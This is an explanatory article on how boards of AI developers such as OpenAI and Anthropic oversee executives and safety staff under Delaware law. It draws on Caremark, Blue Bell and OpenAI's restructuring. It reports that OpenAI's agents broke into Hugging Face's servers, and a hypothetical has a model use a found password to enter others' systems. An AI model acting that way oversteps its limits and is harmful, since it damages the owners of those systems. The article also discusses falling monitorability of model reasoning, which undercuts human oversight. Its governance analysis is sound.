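# Board Oversight and Conflicts Between Executives and Technical Staff in AI Companies

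## Boards, chief executives and technical staff in AI companies

A board of directors appoints a company's chief executive, oversees that person's work and can dismiss them, but does not run the company day to day. Nearly every large company has one. Directors have long had to oversee executives who know more about the business than they do, and this problem is especially acute in companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Directors there are responsible for a technology that they understand much less well than the chief executive does, and most of the senior researchers and engineers who understand it best work for the chief executive.

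The best-documented cases come from OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him the same month. In late 2026, the company was still in open dispute with some of its former safety researchers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was founded by former OpenAI employees. Google and Meta develop comparable models inside much larger corporations, where one board oversees AI along with advertising and many other businesses.

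### What a board does

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both Delaware corporations. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, a corporation is managed "by or under the direction of" its board, so the directors may run the company themselves or oversee others who do. Three people who own a workshop may serve as its board and manage it themselves, but the directors of a company with thousands of employees can only direct others.

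Directors also act as a body. Unless the company's rules provide otherwise, a majority of them must attend for a meeting to be valid, and a majority of those present decides. A single director with a concern can ask questions and vote, but cannot give orders to anyone in the company.

A company's officers direct its daily work. They include the chief executive, the finance chief and, in an AI company, often a chief scientist or technology chief. The officers and the managers under them, together called the management, choose which model (the trained program at the core of an AI product) to build next, hire staff and plan releases. *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's plain-language guide to its corporate law, lists long-term strategy and the hiring and firing of executive officers among the board's own decisions. A board can therefore reject a chief executive's plan or replace the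 chief executive, but it does not normally give engineers their daily instructions.

One person can be both a director and an officer. Altman sits on OpenAI's board, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, names its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a director and its president, Daniela Amodei, as chair of the board. Companies also have independent directors, who are not executives and have no tie to the company or its chief executive likely to sway their judgment.

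Most independent directors have other jobs. For example, in July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced the appointment of David Vélez and Robin Vince to OpenAI's boards. Vélez runs Nubank and Vince runs BNY, both large financial companies. Fewer directors on these boards have expertise in AI. One who does is Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026. The OpenAI Foundation noted when it appointed him that he led OpenAI's research from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

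Boards delegate some of their work to committees. In Delaware, a committee of directors can exercise nearly all the board's powers over matters assigned to it, though it cannot, for instance, change the company's bylaws. The most important committee in OpenAI's history is the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). When OpenAI formed it in May 2024, its members included employees such as chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and head of security Matt Knight. Carrier Management (2024) reported that the committee's first task was to spend 90 days evaluating safety practices and then make recommendations to the board. The SSC is now a committee of the nonprofit's board and can require the company to halt a release. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that the Delaware attorney general secured this power in 2025.

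Since directors cannot inspect everything, the law lets them rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. Delaware also expects them to read these reports critically. In an AI company, reading the reports critically is much harder than relying on them. A director who has never run a safety test may not know what to ask to find the weak point in a summary of one.

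The goals directors are supposed to pursue depend on the kind of organisation. An ordinary business corporation has shareholders, who own it and can usually vote its directors out, while a nonprofit has a mission and no owners. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, explained the difference to a jury in May 2026 as a paid expert for Elon Musk in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), he said that a nonprofit's board oversees the staff rather than managing the organisation, that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is among its most important jobs, and that it may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission.

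A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with shareholders, but the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires its directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. The public benefit in Anthropic's charter is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The statute does not rank the three interests, so directors can fulfill their duty either by delaying a profitable model for safety reasons or by releasing it.

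OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In October 2025 it reorganised into a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a public benefit corporation whose directors the Foundation appoints and can remove. At Anthropic, a Long-Term Benefit Trust with no financial stake in the company elects a majority of the board.

### Senior technical staff

Senior technical staff are the chief scientists, chief technology officers, research leads and safety leads who have knowledge of the models that directors lack. Some are officers and a few are founders, but most are employees a level or two below the chief executive. Every engineering company has people like this, but those in AI companies differ in four ways.

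Technical staff see test results first. In October 2026 Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the SSC that people who work on safety "see risks before anyone else". Their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, defended their own conduct, so they had every reason to stress the value of their work, but their claim about who sees risks first is hard to dispute. Korbak had been looking for the cause of a drop in "monitorability" in OpenAI's newest models, meaning how well a reader can catch misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. No director could have known about the drop until somebody at Korbak's level had noticed it, measured it and reported it upwards.

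They are also scarce. The careers in the letter suggest how small the field is. Korbak had come to OpenAI from Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the British government's AI safety institute, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which OpenAI later hired to assess its models. A company that loses several such people at once may lose an entire line of research. In May 2024, Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* checked on ten people OpenAI had credited on a safety grants programme five months earlier and found that three were still at the company.

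Many technical staff own a good deal of the company they work for. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the seven people who founded Anthropic in 2021 include its chief science officer, its chief architect and the head of its research into the inner workings of models. Financial Express reported that each founder held about 240 million shares before the company's stock market listing in November 2026. Each holding was worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83 (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). Founders are an extreme case, but ordinary researchers hold equity too. Staff who are already rich can afford to resign over a principle, while those whose wealth is still tied up in the company stand to lose money from a delayed product or a public quarrel. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, said he had given up his equity to be free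 to criticise the company.

Technical staff can also leave for a competitor at short notice. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led its alignment work, left for Anthropic in August 2024. By the following February he had moved to Thinking Machines, a start-up that OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati had just launched. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported these moves and said that Lilian Weng, once OpenAI's safety lead, had also joined Murati's company. Such moves have continued. When a senior safety and policy executive announced in July 2026 that they would leave OpenAI, Chang noted in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (2026) that several former colleagues were already at Anthropic.

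Because technical staff can leave for rivals, formal authority, the legal right to decide, differs from real authority, the actual influence over what happens. A chief scientist may have no vote on company decisions, but a chief executive who overrules one risks losing that person to a rival. A board that dismisses a popular chief executive may find that much of the staff is ready to leave too.

### Conflicts over facts, priorities and candour

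Executives and technical staff sometimes take the same side. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that the signatories included Pachocki of OpenAI and the chief scientist of Meta's AI laboratory, as well as a chief executive, Dario Amodei. When the two groups disagree, it helps directors to identify what the disagreement is about, because a remedy that suits one kind of disagreement can be useless for another.

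Some conflicts are about facts. A safety lead may believe that a model is too dangerous to release while the chief executive believes that it is safe enough, and both may be honest. Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes such judgement calls and cannot guarantee that it will spot every capability it ought to restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Directors need better evidence to resolve these conflicts. They can ask to see the test results rather than a summary, hear the safety lead and the chief executive together, or bring in outside testers. Replacing the chief executive would achieve little, since the successor would face the same ambiguous results.

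Evidence alone cannot settle whether a model is safe enough, because that is partly a choice about how much risk to accept. A test can estimate how often a model helps with dangerous requests, but someone still has to decide what rate is tolerable. Directors can decide this in advance by approving a safety framework, a developer's published rules on which risks it tests for and which safeguards it requires before going further. A threshold is easier to agree on before a particular launch depends on it.

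People can agree completely about the facts and still disagree about priorities. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, said on resigning in May 2024 that the team had been "struggling for compute". The team worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and Transformer reported that OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. Leike had an obvious interest in a bigger share, but no experiment could have shown how many chips should go to long-range safety research and how many to the next product. Experiments can't settle most arguments about release dates either, so somebody with authority has to decide.

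Directors have to decide the part of the allocation of computing power that belongs to the board. They are still overseeing the company if they set a minimum share for safety research, put it in writing and ask each quarter for the actual figure, but they have started managing it if they allot chips week by week. The quarterly figure matters because it lets directors check whether a promise about computing power was kept, even when they cannot judge the research.

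Some conflicts are about whether the chief executive is telling the truth. Tasha McCauley, one of the OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Altman, testified in a deposition played at the 2026 trial: "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." More reports do not help directors in that position if they all come through the chief executive. The directors need sources that the chief executive does not control, such as private conversations with senior staff, original documents or an outside investigator, and eventually they have to decide whether the chief executive can stay. The chief executive needs an independent inquiry as much as the board does, because senior staff have their own ambitions and grudges, and someone who lost an argument about priorities may later remember it as deception.

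A dispute over a model release can concern an executive's honesty as well as the model's safety. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyer asked Schizer to assume that Altman had released a model called GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the jury found Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits, so the premise remained an allegation. But a board that faced those facts and treated them only as a disagreement about safety would test the model, find it harmless and close the matter without investigating the false statements.

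Executives can also doubt the candour of their staff. OpenAI said it dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni for mishandling sensitive information, which it called a breach of trust. Balesni said the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reported both accounts, and OpenAI gave few specifics. Because the accounts differ, a director would have to establish whether the conflict was about candour or priorities before choosing a remedy.

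### Events from 2015 to 2026

- 2015: OpenAI starts as a nonprofit.
- 2019: OpenAI creates a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control.
- 2021: Former OpenAI staff found Anthropic.
- Late 2022: OpenAI launches ChatGPT, a date given in Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.
- November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman as chief executive, then reinstates him.
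- March 2024: Altman regains a seat on the board after an investigation.
- May 2024: Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI, which closes their Superalignment team and forms the SSC.
- 28 October 2025: OpenAI announces its reorganisation into the OpenAI Foundation and the OpenAI PBC.
- 18 May 2026: A jury rejects Musk's claims against OpenAI as too late.
- July 2026: OpenAI discloses that its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models; employees of AI companies publish *Pacing the Frontier*.
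- 8 September 2026: The researcher Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic, as reported in 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026).
- 9 September 2026: Paul Christiano joins the OpenAI Foundation's board and the SSC.
- 9 October 2026: OpenAI publicly defends its dismissal of three safety researchers the week before.
- 16 November 2026: OpenAI signs agreements with four outside assessors, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.
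- November 2026: Anthropic lists its shares on the stock market.

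## What the law requires of directors

Directors can harm a company by making a bad decision or by never learning of a problem that somebody should have brought to them. Courts in Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, almost never hold directors liable for a bad decision. They hold directors liable for missing a problem only if the directors did not honestly try to find out about such problems.

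The business judgment rule protects directors from liability for bad decisions. A judge presumes that directors acted in good faith and does not ask whether their decision was wise. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996), Chancellor William Allen wrote that a judge who finds a decision "stupid" or "egregious" still has no ground for holding the directors liable if they used a rational process or were trying in good faith to advance the company's interests. Judges and juries are badly placed to second-guess business decisions, and shareholders who want better judgment can elect other directors.

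The rule also covers the decision to dismiss a chief executive. In *DSM Holdco, Inc. v. Demoulas* (2026), the directors of a supermarket company had suspended and then dismissed a chief executive who ran the business well but had long resisted the board's oversight. The Delaware Court of Chancery found that the directors had acted in good faith and ruled for them. Delaware law would also protect an AI company's board that dismissed a commercially successful chief executive for resisting its oversight.

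### The duty of oversight

The business judgment rule does not protect directors who never made a decision. Caremark was a health-care company with about 7,000 employees and ninety branches. Prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients, which federal law forbade for patients on public insurance. Shareholders sued the directors in August 1994, immediately after the first indictment, although the directors apparently did not know the details. The company later pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid a total of about $250 million.

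In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), the Delaware Supreme Court had ruled that directors need not run a "corporate system of espionage" when they have no cause for suspicion. Allen read that ruling narrowly. In his view, directors may assume that employees are honest until they have reason to think otherwise, but they must still try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for getting important information to them in time. They can decide how detailed that system should be. Only "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would make them liable. Allen admitted that this test is hard for shareholders to meet, but he argued that an easier one would discourage qualified people from joining boards. Caremark had an audit plan, an outside auditor and an ethics manual with a confidential hotline, so Allen called the claims against its directors extremely weak. He approved a settlement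 that mainly required new reporting procedures.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's standard ten years later, after the bank AmSouth had paid $50 million because employees failed to comply with a law against money laundering. As the law firm Morris James summarised the ruling in Morris James' *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), directors can breach the duty in two ways:

- They "utterly failed" to set up any system of reporting or controls.
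- They set up a system but consciously failed to monitor it.

In both cases, directors are liable only if they knew they were not doing their duty, according to the passage of the ruling printed in Compliance Week. Bad faith here means that knowing failure, and carelessness is not enough. The court treated it as a breach of the duty of loyalty to the company, which matters because a Delaware company's charter can excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty. AmSouth's directors won because they had put considerable resources into compliance. The court criticised the shareholders for trying to "equate bad outcome with bad faith", a line quoted in NAFCU's *Board of Director Lawsuit Based on BSA Violations*.

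### The Blue Bell case

Shareholders usually lost such cases before trial because most boards could point to a committee or a regular report. The board of Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, could not. In 2015, listeria bacteria from the company's factories killed three people. Blue Bell recalled all its products, shut all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce.

The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) recounts a shareholder's allegations about what managers at an ice cream company knew before a 2015 recall. From 2009 inspectors found condensation dripping into ice cream cartons, standing water and other failures, and they reported some of these directly to the chief executive, Paul Kruse. Tests found listeria five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014, but the minutes of the board's 2014 meetings do not mention it. In September 2014 the head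 of operations told directors that an outside sanitation audit had gone well. The board met on 19 February 2015, six days after the company learned that Texas officials had found listeria in its products, and still did not discuss it. Directors first heard about the listeria on 25 February, two days after a limited recall had begun, and they left the response to management.

Using the company's own records, the shareholder alleged that:

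- no board committee dealt with food safety;
- no rule required managers to keep the board informed about it;
- the board had no schedule for considering it;
- managers received warnings that they did not pass on;
- managers gave the board favourable information but held back important reports that painted a different picture;
- the minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety.

A lower court had dismissed the claim because Blue Bell had sanitation manuals, an outside laboratory and government inspections, and its managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The court thought the shareholder was complaining that these controls had worked badly, which is not a breach of the directors' duty. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed. It said the manuals and inspections showed only that managers were following some of the rules, and that managers discuss operations at every company's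 board meetings. For a company with a single product, it held, that product's safety was "mission critical", and the directors had to try to set up a system for the board itself to monitor it.

The court decided only that the lawsuit could go ahead. It took the shareholder's allegations as true, as judges must at that stage, and did not find that any director had acted in bad faith. For an AI company, the favourable audit may be the most useful detail in the case, because a board can receive safety information and still hear only the good news.

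### Executives have the duty too

In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), shareholders accused the company's former head of human resources, David Fairhurst, of ignoring widespread sexual harassment and of harassing employees himself. Fairhurst argued that only directors owe a duty of oversight. The court held that officers owe it too, within their own areas of responsibility. Officers must try to gather the information the board will need, report warning signs upwards and deal with the problems that fall to them. An officer who receives credible evidence of lawbreaking cannot ignore it on the ground that it falls outside their area. Officers, like directors, are liable for breaching the duty only if they acted in bad faith.

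If a chief scientist or head of safety is an officer, this duty applies to a dangerous test result, even when the chief executive would prefer that the board not hear of it. The ruling is less helpful for researchers a level or two below, who often learn of such results first.

Few shareholders succeed with such claims, and the McDonald's shareholders failed. The court dismissed the claims against the directors in March 2023 because the alleged facts did not suggest that they had acted in bad faith, according to JD Supra. It also dismissed the claims against Fairhurst because the shareholders had not met the conditions for suing on the company's behalf, Duane Morris reported.

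### Does the duty cover model safety?

No Delaware court had ruled on an oversight claim about AI risk by May 2026, when Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, took stock of the question. The case for applying the duty to AI developers therefore rests on analogy with Blue Bell:

1. Model safety is critical to the business of a company that develops AI models.
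2. When a risk is critical to the business, directors must try to set up board-level reporting on it.
3. Directors of an AI developer who have no board-level reporting on model safety therefore face a credible claim of bad faith.

The case that safety is critical is easiest to make for Anthropic and OpenAI, which depend on their models much as Blue Bell depended on ice cream. Anthropic's charter also names the responsible development of AI as its public benefit, so its directors could hardly call safety a side issue. The harm is also no longer hypothetical, since *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (Petrin, 2026) lists reported cases and lawsuits that link chatbots to suicides, a murder, delusions and defamation. The case is harder to make for Google or Meta, where AI models are one business among several, although a large company can have more than one critical risk.

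Lawyers who advise boards largely accept that a critical risk requires board-level reporting. *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026), a guest post on The D&O Diary, argues that directors cannot rely on whatever managers choose to report about such a risk. It cites a 2021 ruling that applied the Blue Bell reasoning to aircraft safety at Boeing. *Does AI Care About Caremark?*, by the law firm Akin Gump, argues that scattered oversight by operating teams is not enough. Law firms sell advice on governance, so they have some reason to read the duty broadly, but the Blue Bell ruling supports them on this point.

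Judges ask whether directors tried to oversee the company, so a board with a safety committee, a regular schedule and a rule about which incidents must reach it would probably satisfy its oversight duty even if the system worked poorly.

*Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Matera, 2026) argues that AI changes how directors prove their good faith but not the legal standard they must meet. Matera wrote mainly about companies that use AI to monitor compliance. Their directors do not need to understand how a model works internally, but they do need to respond to signs that the monitoring is failing, which may include a fall in the number of alerts. The same reasoning applies to AI developers. Tomek Korbak was investigating why OpenAI's newest models had become harder to monitor. A board that heard about this change would have received a warning, even if the models had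 passed every safety test.

The analogy's weak point is that Blue Bell's problem was partly legal. Food makers must obey detailed safety regulations, and the Delaware Supreme Court wrote of a duty to monitor "central compliance risks". Courts treat business risk differently. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed an oversight claim against Citigroup's directors although the bank had lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages. Citigroup had procedures for monitoring risk, and the court would not let the duty of oversight undo the protection directors have when they misjudge a risk. Directors who release a model that occasionally helps with something dangerous may likewise have misjudged a risk without breaking any law. Akin Gump contrasted AI with matters such as insider trading, where regulations give boards a baseline to follow.

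In its Blue Bell ruling, the Delaware Supreme Court described directors as having to monitor whether the business is viable as well as whether it follows regulations, and it called food safety a matter of both consumer safety and compliance. The law on AI is also developing. Petrin argued that court rulings on when companies must pay for harm done by AI will help define what directors have to watch for. Statutes such as the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act make more parts of model safety a matter of legal compliance. The argument that directors must monitor model safety is therefore fairly strong for incidents that break a law or are likely to lead to damages. It is weaker for dangers that no law yet addresses, which may include some of those that most worry safety researchers.

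### Who can sue, and with what evidence

Directors owe the duty of oversight to the company, and a shareholder who wants to enforce it has to sue on the company's behalf. People injured by a product can sue the company for damages, but they cannot bring an oversight claim against its directors.

Before suing, shareholders must normally ask the board to bring the case itself, or show that too many directors could not judge the request impartially. This requirement nearly ended the Blue Bell lawsuit. The directors held fifteen votes in total, and the shareholder had to cast doubt on the impartiality of directors holding eight. The lower court counted only seven, but the Delaware Supreme Court added an eighth, held by W.J. Rankin, a retired finance chief who owed his 28-year career to the Kruse family. The family had also led a campaign that raised more than $450,000 to name a college building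 after him.

Listing a company's shares makes a lawsuit more likely. Anyone could buy Anthropic shares from November 2026, though shareholders can generally sue only over events that happened while they owned shares. OpenAI's shareholders are a smaller group, and many are employees or business partners with reasons to stay on good terms with the company.

A shareholder also needs evidence before the case begins. The Blue Bell shareholder used a legal right to inspect company records to obtain the board's minutes, which were damaging because they did not mention listeria. Delaware narrowed this right in 2025, and most requests now cover only formal documents, such as minutes and board papers, not emails. A shareholder could still show that a board never discussed safety, but it is now harder to show that directors knew of a problem their minutes do not mention. The change therefore gives the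 most protection to directors who heard a warning informally.

Even the cases that survive dismissal rarely end in a judgment. The first oversight claim of this kind to reach trial, against Mark Zuckerberg and other Meta leaders over the misuse of Facebook users' data, settled in July 2025 after one day of trial. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Deal Cuts Short Landmark Test of Corporate Oversight Law* (2025) noted that no shareholder had ever won by proving a total lack of oversight. The shareholders had sought at least $7 billion but settled for $190 million, and insurers were to pay under the deal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026). A director who expects an insurer to pay has less to fear from the law than the size of the settlement suggests, although DLA Piper (2025) thought the prospect of testifying had made the defendants more willing to settle.

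Companies can also reincorporate outside Delaware. DLA Piper reported that some were moving to states whose courts they consider more predictable, such as Nevada, which has written the business judgment rule into statute.

### Public benefit corporations and nonprofits

Directors of a PBC owe the same duty of oversight but have more interests to balance. This gives them more freedom, because the Delaware Code protects a balancing decision that is informed, free of conflicts of interest and not so unreasonable that no sensible person would approve it. The public whom the company promises to benefit cannot sue over the balance, and shareholders can sue only if they together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, either 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic, many investment funds could meet that condition. At OpenAI, which is unlisted, a 2% stake would cost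 more than $4 billion, since the nonprofit's stake alone was worth an estimated $200 billion when The Mendocino Voice covered the trial in May 2026.

OpenAI's directors also have less freedom than those of other PBCs. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) reports that they may consider only the company's mission on questions of safety and security. Unlike Anthropic's directors, they may not weigh safety against revenue.

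A nonprofit has no shareholders to sue its directors. The state attorney general represents the people the nonprofit is meant to benefit. In OpenAI's case, the Delaware Department of Justice took them to be "all of humanity". An attorney general can act before any harm occurs and does not have to persuade a court that the board is biased. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, spent a year reviewing OpenAI's reorganisation with the help of outside lawyers and a financial adviser. But she has many other duties, and if she decides not to act, hardly anyone else can.

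Nonprofit directors must serve the organisation with care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission, as David Schizer testified at the Musk trial. He objected to the alleged release of GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, partly because safety is central to OpenAI's mission. He thought it equally unacceptable for a chief executive to give the board incomplete or unreliable information. He also said OpenAI's nonprofit had given up a great deal of value in its 2023 and 2025 deals without properly assessing what it got in return.

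Musk's side paid Schizer $1,500 an hour, which came to between $300,000 and $375,000 by the time he testified. He assumed the facts that Musk's lawyer put to him, and he described what nonprofits customarily do, which is not always what the law requires. When OpenAI's lawyer objected that he knew nothing about AI technology, Schizer replied that he did not need to, according to The Mendocino Voice. He was right on the question of honesty, because a board can know that its chief executive has misled it without understanding a model. The objection is stronger on whether a particular model needed another safety review, because that is also a technical question.

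### One incident in three versions

Suppose engineers at an AI developer are testing a new model when it finds a password and uses it to enter another company's servers. The engineers write a report. Two months later, the developer releases the model, which breaks into customers' systems in the same way. The developer pays $500 million in damages, and its shareholders sue the directors.

If the board was never told about a report, the directors' liability depends on why. If the board had no safety committee, no schedule and no rule about reporting incidents, the directors are in the same position as Blue Bell's directors. If it had all of these and an executive hid the report, the directors are probably safe from liability. In 2007, the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim even though managers had deliberately kept information from a company's audit committee. The executive who hid the report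 would face a greater risk of liability than the directors because of the McDonald's ruling.

**The board was told and did nothing.** The directors read the report in March, ask no questions and do not return to it before the release. A good reporting system now counts against them because it proves that they knew. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Red Flags Everywhere!* concludes from a recent case about the credit bureau TransUnion that directors who set up a reporting system but fail to follow up on its reports can still face liability if they acted in bad faith. The shareholders would have to show that the inaction was deliberate, and too prolonged or striking to be explained by carelessness. One neglected report might not be enough, but inaction after the safety lead repeated the warning at three meetings probably would be.

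**The business judgment rule protects directors who weigh a safety concern and release the model anyway, even if they turn out to be wrong.** In such a case, the directors question the safety lead and the chief executive together, examine the test results, ask for a fix and approve the release, and the minutes record their reasons. Asking for many safety reports does not weaken the board's legal position. In 2026, a judge dismissed another shareholder suit against Boeing's directors and refused to treat detailed safety reporting as evidence of disloyalty, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

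Directors lose this protection if they knew that the release was illegal. Robert Rhee's *A Theory of Corporate Bad Faith* (on the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* page) treats knowingly breaking the law as a form of bad faith separate from failed oversight. Looking into a warning is not always enough, either. In *Brewer v. Turner*, a bank's former lawyer wrote to its board that certain overdraft fees were illegal and accused the bank of keeping them while it looked for other revenue to replace them. The directors took some action, but the court still let a claim of bad faith proceed, according to the National Law Review.

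The directors' reasons can also matter. If the minutes show that they released the model because a competitor was about to launch, the law would still protect that business decision at an ordinary company. Anthropic's directors could defend it as one way of balancing the interests they serve. But OpenAI's directors would have broken the condition that they consider only the mission, and the attorney general could enforce that condition.

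## Who appoints the directors, and how independent they are

W.J. Rankin's position at Blue Bell suggests that a director who has no job at a company can still find it hard to judge its chief executive impartially. How readily directors challenge a chief executive depends on who appointed them, who can remove them and what they stand to lose.

The word "independent" can mean three different things:

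- **Independence from management.** The director is not an executive and does not owe a job, a business deal or a career to one.
- **Independence from investors' money.** The director does not get richer when the company's value rises.
- **Independence from management's information and staff.** The director can find things out, and get work done, without relying on people who report to the chief executive.

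A director can be independent of management, independent of investors, or familiar with the company's models without being all three. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that before Anthropic listed its shares, its preferred shareholders (mostly investors whose shares carry extra rights) had elected one of its directors, Yasmin Razavi. She is a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital, so she was independent of Anthropic's management but not of its investors. Ilya Sutskever was both OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its directors in 2023. He knew the models first-hand, but he worked for the chief executive he was supposed to oversee. Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, has never been part of the company's management, but he has to rely on its employees for most of what he learns about an unreleased model.

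Formal rules mostly cover directors' ties to management, such as being on the payroll, which are the easiest to check. It is much harder to tell whether a director would know what to ask if the chief executive's staff left something out.

### OpenAI's two boards

Until 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit managed the for-profit business directly. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed that a new public benefit corporation run the business instead, while the nonprofit focused on charitable work in areas such as health care and education. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed OpenAI to change the plan, and in 2025 it agreed to leave the nonprofit in control of the new company.

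Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the old structure, the proposal and the result. The coalition had campaigned against the restructuring, but it called the result a substantial improvement on the proposal. It also said that the nonprofit no longer manages the business and has no special right to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), the highly capable AI that OpenAI was founded to develop safely.

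The OpenAI Foundation's remaining control over OpenAI's public benefit corporation (PBC) rests largely on its special Class N shares. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), only the Foundation can appoint the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or give other shares a vote in electing directors. The Foundation may give up its Class N shares, but it must notify the attorney general at least 21 days before agreeing to reduce their rights.

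Shareholders other than the Foundation can also remove a PBC director by a two-thirds vote, as Not For Private Gain pointed out, but they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. This would be difficult if the Foundation objected. It held about 26% of the shares after the restructuring, so if each share carries one vote, about nine-tenths of the remaining votes would have to go against the director. The Foundation would then choose the replacement. Still, a director who wanted to delay a very profitable model would know that angry investors had a way to remove them.

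The OpenAI Foundation's board chooses its own new members, as many charities' boards do. The directors who control OpenAI therefore answer to each other and, if they break the law or the 2025 conditions, to the attorneys general.

#### Nine directors on both boards

In October 2026 the Foundation had eleven directors, and nine of them also sat on the PBC's board. This overlap weakens the Foundation's control more than any legal detail does. If the Foundation's board met to consider removing the PBC's directors for neglecting the mission, nine of its eleven members would be voting on their own removal.

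The attorneys general asked for a small correction to the overlap between the two boards. The chair of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) must sit only on the Foundation's board, and at least one other director had to do the same within a year of the restructuring. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) noted that OpenAI had not yet named that other director and that the two directors who had joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sat on both boards. OpenAI met the requirement by appointing Paul Christiano on 9 September, about seven weeks before the deadline.

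The two attorneys general worded this condition differently. The Delaware Department of Justice required the Foundation to have at least two directors who do not serve on the PBC's board, and Kolter and Christiano clearly satisfy that. The California agreement refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit). Read strictly, this could mean that someone already on the Foundation's board in October 2025 had to leave the PBC's board. Christiano joined the Foundation's board later, so his appointment might not satisfy that reading. But even the *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard that critics of the restructuring published around its first anniversary, accepted that the appointment met the requirement, while calling it the bare minimum.

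Christiano is more independent than most of the other directors. He is not an executive, has said he owns no OpenAI shares, and can judge technical evidence for himself. His main outside tie is to the US government. He advises its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models. The OpenAI Foundation said he would recuse himself at the center from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He is a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. Kolter can also attend the PBC board's meetings and must receive everything its directors regularly receive. Both are well informed and can ask difficult questions and record their objections, but they cannot outvote their nine colleagues.

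Some critics wanted the nonprofit completely separated from the company. Eyes On OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, argued that the attorneys general should make OpenAI transfer its assets to an independent charity. LAist reported that the proposal was modelled on Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that began as a nonprofit, moved its assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s, and then gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. An independent charity would have had no divided loyalties, but it would also have had no control over OpenAI's models unless it held something like the Class N shares. The attorneys general kept the two organisations together for the sake of that control.

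#### What the mission-only rule covers

When deciding safety and security questions, the PBC's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission. This rule is supposed to make up for the overlap between the boards. If a director must ignore shareholders' interests on a safety question, it should matter less which board the director is sitting on.

The rule's first weakness is its unclear scope. OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security", and the contract that gives the SSC its approval rights is also private. This leaves it unclear whether the rule covers lobbying against an AI safety law, which affects both safety and profits. Not For Private Gain criticized the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying.

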